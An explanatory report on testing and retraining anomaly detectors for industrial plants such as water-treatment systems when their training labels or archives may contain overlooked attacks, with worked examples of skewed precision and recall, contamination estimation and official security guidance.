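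Suppose an archive contains 20 equally common kinds of attack, and 5% of attack records are labelled normal. If the errors are random, each kind keeps about 95% of its correct labels, and any of these methods should cope. If the same 5% of errors all fall on one kind, it has no correct labels left. Co-teaching will easily fit that kind's "normal" labels, confident learning will predict "normal" with high confidence, and CoLD's subsets may well be consistent with the wrong label. Overall recall might fall by only five percentage points, even though the detector misses every attack of that kind.

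Less extreme errors can also be harder to find than artificial ones. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tests its methods on images and reports smaller gains on datasets with real errors. It suggests this is because real errors tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where they are hard to spot but do less damage. That may be true of photographs that a person finds ambiguous, but it is less reassuring when a script has mislabelled every instance of an obvious attack, as many of the errors in SR-BH2020 show.

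An intruder who can edit labels would deliberately cluster the errors. Diochnos gives an example in which an attacker misleads a classifier by changing just over half of the labels in a chosen part of the data. By the same reasoning, an intruder could hide an attack that makes up 2% of an archive by changing only slightly more than 1% of the archive's labels.

A more realistic experiment would mislabel all records of one attack type, or everything from one afternoon, and report recall for that attack alone. Until someone runs it, an operator should treat scores at 40% random label noise as evidence about careless labelling only, and look for systematic errors using information independent of the labels, such as incident timelines and the settings of the labelling tool.

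## How can operators test a detector when no data is certainly clean?

Wrong labels do harm again when an operator uses them to test the finished detector. Researchers usually avoid this by testing on data whose labels they trust. Ozbek and colleagues and Nkashama and colleagues both used trusted labels to set their thresholds. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) explains that existing methods pick the threshold with the best test results because the best threshold depends on the share of anomalies in the data, which nobody knows in practice. An operator whose labels may be wrong can't rely on those results.

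### Scores from wrong labels

Suppose a test set has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. The security team noticed only half of these, so the other 500 are labelled "normal". Detector A catches 80% of both the noticed and the missed attack records. Detector B catches 95% of those labelled as attacks but only 25% of those the team missed. Each detector also raises false alarms on 495 (0.5%) of the 99,000 truly normal records.

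| | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 62% | 31% | 55% | 43% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| F1-score | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Detector A raises 1,295 alarms, and 800 of them are attacks, so its true precision is 62%. But 400 of those attacks are mislabelled as normal and count as false alarms in the test, so the measured precision is 400/1,295, or 31%. The measured recall is correct only because A catches correctly labelled and mislabelled attacks at the same rate.

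Attacks that nobody noticed are usually harder to detect than those in incident reports, so B is the more realistic case. B looks better than A on every measure but misses twice as many attacks.

Contaminated training data can easily produce a detector like B. If the same kind of hidden attack occurs in both the training archive and the test set, the detector learns to accept it, and the test counts the missing alarm as a correct decision. Cleaning the archive could then lower measured precision, because the detector would start to catch these attacks and the test would count each detection as a false alarm. An operator might conclude that cleaning had made the detector worse.

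An analyst can correct the estimate of precision with fairly little work by reviewing a sample of the apparent false alarms. Detector A has 895 of them, and 400 are real attacks. If the analyst checks 100 at random and finds 45 attacks, the true precision probably lies between 55% and 69%.

Recall is much harder to correct, because the missed attacks are among nearly 99,000 records that raised no alarm. A random sample of 1,000 records that are labelled normal and raised no alarm would contain about one hidden attack for A and about four for B. These counts are too small to compare the detectors reliably, even if the analyst recognises every attack.

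### Estimating the contamination ratio

An operator who knew the share of attacks in the archive could set a threshold or choose a cleaning method with more confidence. The simplest way to estimate that share is to check a random sample of records. If 20 out of 2,000 are attacks, the share is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. In a plant, the sample should come from many periods, since 2,000 consecutive seconds might all belong to one event. The method also needs someone who can tell which records are attacks. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* points out that known-good labels don't help when the labels are in doubt.

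*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* presents γGMM, a method that needs no labels. It has four steps:

1. Ten different detectors score every record, so each record becomes a list of ten anomaly scores.
2. The program groups these lists into clusters by fitting a mixture of bell curves.
3. It ranks the clusters, putting those with consistently high scores first, and calculates the probability that each consists of anomalies. A cluster can count as anomalous only if every cluster ranked above it does.
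4. It combines these probabilities with the sizes of the clusters to get a probability distribution for the contamination ratio.

The user has to estimate how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies and how likely it is that anomalies make up more than 15% of the data. Both estimates default to 1%. Other values between 0.01% and 10% made little difference in the experiments.

Suppose the three highest-ranked clusters hold 1%, 2% and 5% of the records. The first is anomalous with a probability of 0.99. If it is, the second is anomalous with a probability of 0.8, and if both are, the third is with a probability of 0.1. No other cluster can be anomalous. The possible ratios are then:

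| Anomalous clusters | Contamination ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.01 |
| First | 1% | 0.20 |
| First two | 3% | 0.71 |
| All three | 8% | 0.08 |

The average is 3.0%, but the distribution also tells the operator that 8% is possible.

On 22 datasets, two of them from wind turbines with iced blades, the estimates were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 alternatives. An error of 2.6 points hardly matters if a fifth of the archive consists of attacks, but if the true ratio is 1%, it could produce an estimate of zero or 3.6%. Setting thresholds from the estimate instead of the true ratio lowered the best detectors' F1-scores by about 12% on average, and the loss varied widely between datasets.

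For security data, γGMM's assumptions are a bigger worry than its average error. It assumes that every cluster is entirely normal or entirely anomalous and that anomalies make up no more than 25% of the data. It also runs its ten detectors on the contaminated archive. Some of them, such as the nearest-neighbour detector and LOF, give low scores to attacks with many near-copies, so a long attack could end up in a normal cluster. The method could also place a rare but legitimate start-up in an anomalous cluster. It therefore estimates the share of records that these detectors score as unusual, which may be higher or lower than the share of attacks.

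Masakuna and colleagues say research on estimating the ratio is still at an early stage. Until it improves, operators should treat any single estimate as a rough guide.

### Five tests for an operator

The most direct test is to stage attacks, since the operator then knows exactly when they happened. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by agencies from seven countries, recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then trying the detector in production. A cheaper method is to alter a copy of the plant's recorded readings, though the recording won't show how the plant would have responded to the false values.

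Staged attacks can reveal blind spots only for the kinds of attack that testers think to stage. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, report on several years of experiments with SWaT, many of them while the plant was running. They consider it infeasible to test attacks on all combinations of components, and they warn that good results in a simulator may not carry over to a working plant. Even a detector that catches 20 out of 20 staged attacks could still miss up to 14% of similar attacks. The time to detection is also worth recording, because an alarm that sounds after the tank has overflowed is of little use.

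In a second test, which needs no attacks, the operator trains one model on each of several periods and compares the models. If an intruder froze the tank's level reading in a tenth of March's records, the March model would predict that the level rises by 15 mm a minute during filling, while the models for the other months would predict 20. The operator should then find out what happened in March. Unlike the window search on UGR'16, this comparison doesn't need labelled test data. But it can't distinguish an attack from a new pump, and an intruder present in every period would affect all the models alike.

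The operator can also add known attacks to the training data and measure how much detection falls. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* notes that studies typically cover contamination ratios from 0% to 20%. An operator should begin well below 1%, however, because a few copies of an attack are enough to defeat some detectors. Adding whole attacks is better than adding scattered records, because a real oversight would leave a whole attack in the archive.

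The attack records added to the training set must not appear in the test set. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026), which works with images, removes every injected anomaly from the test data and repeats the experiment with different ones. A plant operator should test on a separate attack of the same kind and on attacks of other kinds. The first test shows whether an overlooked attack in the training data would hide later attacks of the same kind, and the second shows whether it would weaken detection in general.

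If the archive already contains attacks like the added ones, the detector may miss them even before any are added, and adding more will change little. This test measures how sensitive a detector is to further contamination, but not how much contamination the archive already has.

The fourth test uses a period that engineers have verified. The best choice is the plant's commissioning, when specialists were on site and perhaps before the plant was connected to an outside network. The operator keeps this period out of training and uses it to measure false alarms. Fourteen days without a false alarm would mean that the long-run rate is probably below 1.5 a week. The period can also expose swamping. If a detector trained on later data gives high anomaly scores to ordinary filling during commissioning, either the plant has changed or the later data have distorted the detector.

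Commissioning data contain no attacks, so operators can't use them to measure how many attacks the detector would miss. The data also go out of date, and they may not include rare states such as emergency shutdowns.

Operators can also run alarms based on physical rules alongside the learned detector. Engineers derive these rules from the plant's design, so hidden attacks in the training data can't distort them. If a rule raises an alarm and the detector doesn't, the detector may have learned to treat an attack as normal. The comparison works only if engineers set the rules' tolerances without using the training data, since attacks in that data could distort the tolerances too.

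The rules and the detector usually use the same sensor data, so an intruder who keeps every false reading consistent with the others can fool both. Some checks should therefore use other evidence. CISA suggests training staff to compare an AI system's output with separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and with what they can see and hear.

### What the authorities advise

The fullest official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to record where their data came from and to keep a change log that nobody can rewrite. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and a digital signature from whoever makes each revision. If the database fails its certificate check before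 training, the organisation should stop and audit it.

These measures would expose a supplier or intruder who edited the training file after the organisation had hashed it, but not an attack that was in the data from the start. If the historian stored a false water level in January, the file will still have a valid hash, because the hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed.

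The agencies also recommend removing suspicious records before every training run and testing again whenever new data enter the model. Removing suspicious records is sanitisation, and it has the same difficulties. Another suggestion is to add enough good data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That can help a detector such as PCA, but not a nearest-neighbour detector that stores every record.

NSA and its partners write that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt change is more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model. This may be true of typical cases, but it is the hardest part of their advice to apply to a plant. The gradual poisoning in the studies by Kravchik and colleagues was designed to look like drift, and a newly installed pump changes the readings overnight. A maintenance log is better evidence of the cause than the speed of the change.

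The guidance by CISA and its partners covers operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends that operators first consider whether an established tool would meet their needs. Operators who use AI should know what false positives and false negatives to expect and compare the false positives with the number of real events. They should also maintain a "known good state" and set performance limits below which the plant returns to non-AI systems. An operator could use the staged attacks and the commissioning period to set these limits, for example by suspending any detector that misses a staged attack it used to catch.

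All of this is voluntary, and the agencies note that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems rather than OT. CISA's more recent advice addresses different problems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes October guidance on securing the environments where developers test advanced models. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covers December guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks.

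### When should the detector retrain?

A detector that never retrains will eventually raise false alarms as the plant changes. Raman and colleagues saw this on SWaT with AICrit, a detector that combines design knowledge with machine learning. In the 2015 data, the water level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an exercise in 2020, operators let it range from 250 to 1,000 mm, and AICrit raised alarms. An inlet valve had also slowed with age. It took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in the 2015 data and 12 to 15 seconds five years later, which caused more false alarms.

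Raman and colleagues recommend retraining at regular intervals, and automatically when new data differ noticeably from old. But an attack can trigger retraining just as a worn valve can, so someone should review the new readings before the detector trains on them.

When testing whether the data has changed, the size of the difference is a better trigger than the p-value. The comparison of the tank's levels in the two years used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the reported p-value was 0. With 100,000 records on each side, a gap of only 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant, so nearly any two months will show a significant difference. Successive readings from a tank also depend strongly on each other, which makes the test even more likely to find a difference.

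Operators can also leave out the sensors whose readings have drifted. Raman and colleagues cite a study that did this on three water datasets and attributed part of the reduction in false alarms to it. But the detector then no longer monitors those sensors, and an intruder could target one of them.

Waiting before training on new data gives investigators time to find and remove an intrusion. Because the median dwell time is about two weeks, a 30-day delay would keep many intrusions out of the training data. It would help much less against spies, who typically stay for months, and not at all against an intrusion that nobody discovers. Every legitimate change would also cause false alarms for at least 30 days, unless a work order explained the change and engineers approved the new data sooner.

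The operator should compare each new model with a fixed early version as well as with the one it replaces. Suppose an intruder causes each monthly retraining to lower the tank's expected rise by 1 mm a minute. A check that allows a change of 2 mm a minute from the previous model will always miss this, but one that allows 5 mm a minute from the commissioning model will flag it in the sixth month. A real change in the plant will also eventually trigger the second check, and an engineer can then move the reference point and record the reason.

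Operators should also repeat the staged attacks on each new model before deploying it. If the new model misses an attack that the old one detected, the new training data may contain something similar.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Missed attacks are a practical concern for small utilities too. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) mentions recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been connected to the internet. Setting new passwords and disconnecting these devices from the internet would probably protect a small utility more than a better anomaly detector would.

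CISA warns that false alarms in a control room distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes or an unnecessary shutdown. When Raman and colleagues tested four unsupervised detectors on SWaT data, the share of alarms that were false ranged from 35% for a nearest-neighbour detector to 64% for PCA.

Those figures would be far worse in a plant that is rarely under attack. If 12% of the records in that test belonged to attacks, as in the usual SWaT data, the nearest-neighbour detector raised about one false alarm for every two real ones. If attacks made up only 0.1% of records and the error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 74 false alarms for each real one.

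A simple comparison of costs gives a poor threshold for raising alarms. If checking a false alarm costs $50 and a missed attack costs $500,000, it pays to raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.01%. At that probability, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be a real attack. Staff couldn't check them all and would soon stop trying, so each additional false alarm does more harm as their number grows.

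A better approach is to choose the detector and threshold that catch the most staged attacks without raising more alarms than staff can investigate properly, perhaps five a shift. An engineer can review less certain cases the next day. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* proposes a similar method, in which the detector leaves a record unlabelled when the uncertainty is high. The next-day review shouldn't include cases where a delay of a few hours could be dangerous.

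Looking at several readings together can reduce both kinds of error. Raman and colleagues ignore a deviation unless it lasts for a set time, which filters out brief glitches but delays the alarm. They also use CUSUM, which adds up small deviations. In a test of several methods on the running plant, CUSUM had the shortest delay and caught attacks within 9 seconds of launch.

For the water tank, CUSUM could take one reading a minute, subtract an allowance of 2 mm from each gap between the expected and recorded rise, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Normal gaps average zero, so the total stays low. The patient intruder who understates each minute's rise by 4 mm adds 2 mm to the total each time, so an alarm limit of 20 mm would catch the manipulation after ten minutes.

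Contaminated training data can defeat this method too. If the detector has learned from frozen readings in the archive to predict a rise of only 15 mm during filling, the intruder's reading of 16 mm is slightly above the prediction, so the total stays at zero.

When many false alarms come from one operating state, the operator should check the training data for that state before changing the threshold, because contamination may be the cause. Raising the threshold from 5 mm to 8 mm would stop nearly all the false alarms that the detector expecting 15 mm produces during genuine filling. But it would also let an intruder understate the rise by up to 13 mm a minute without being noticed, instead of the 5 mm that a clean detector would allow.
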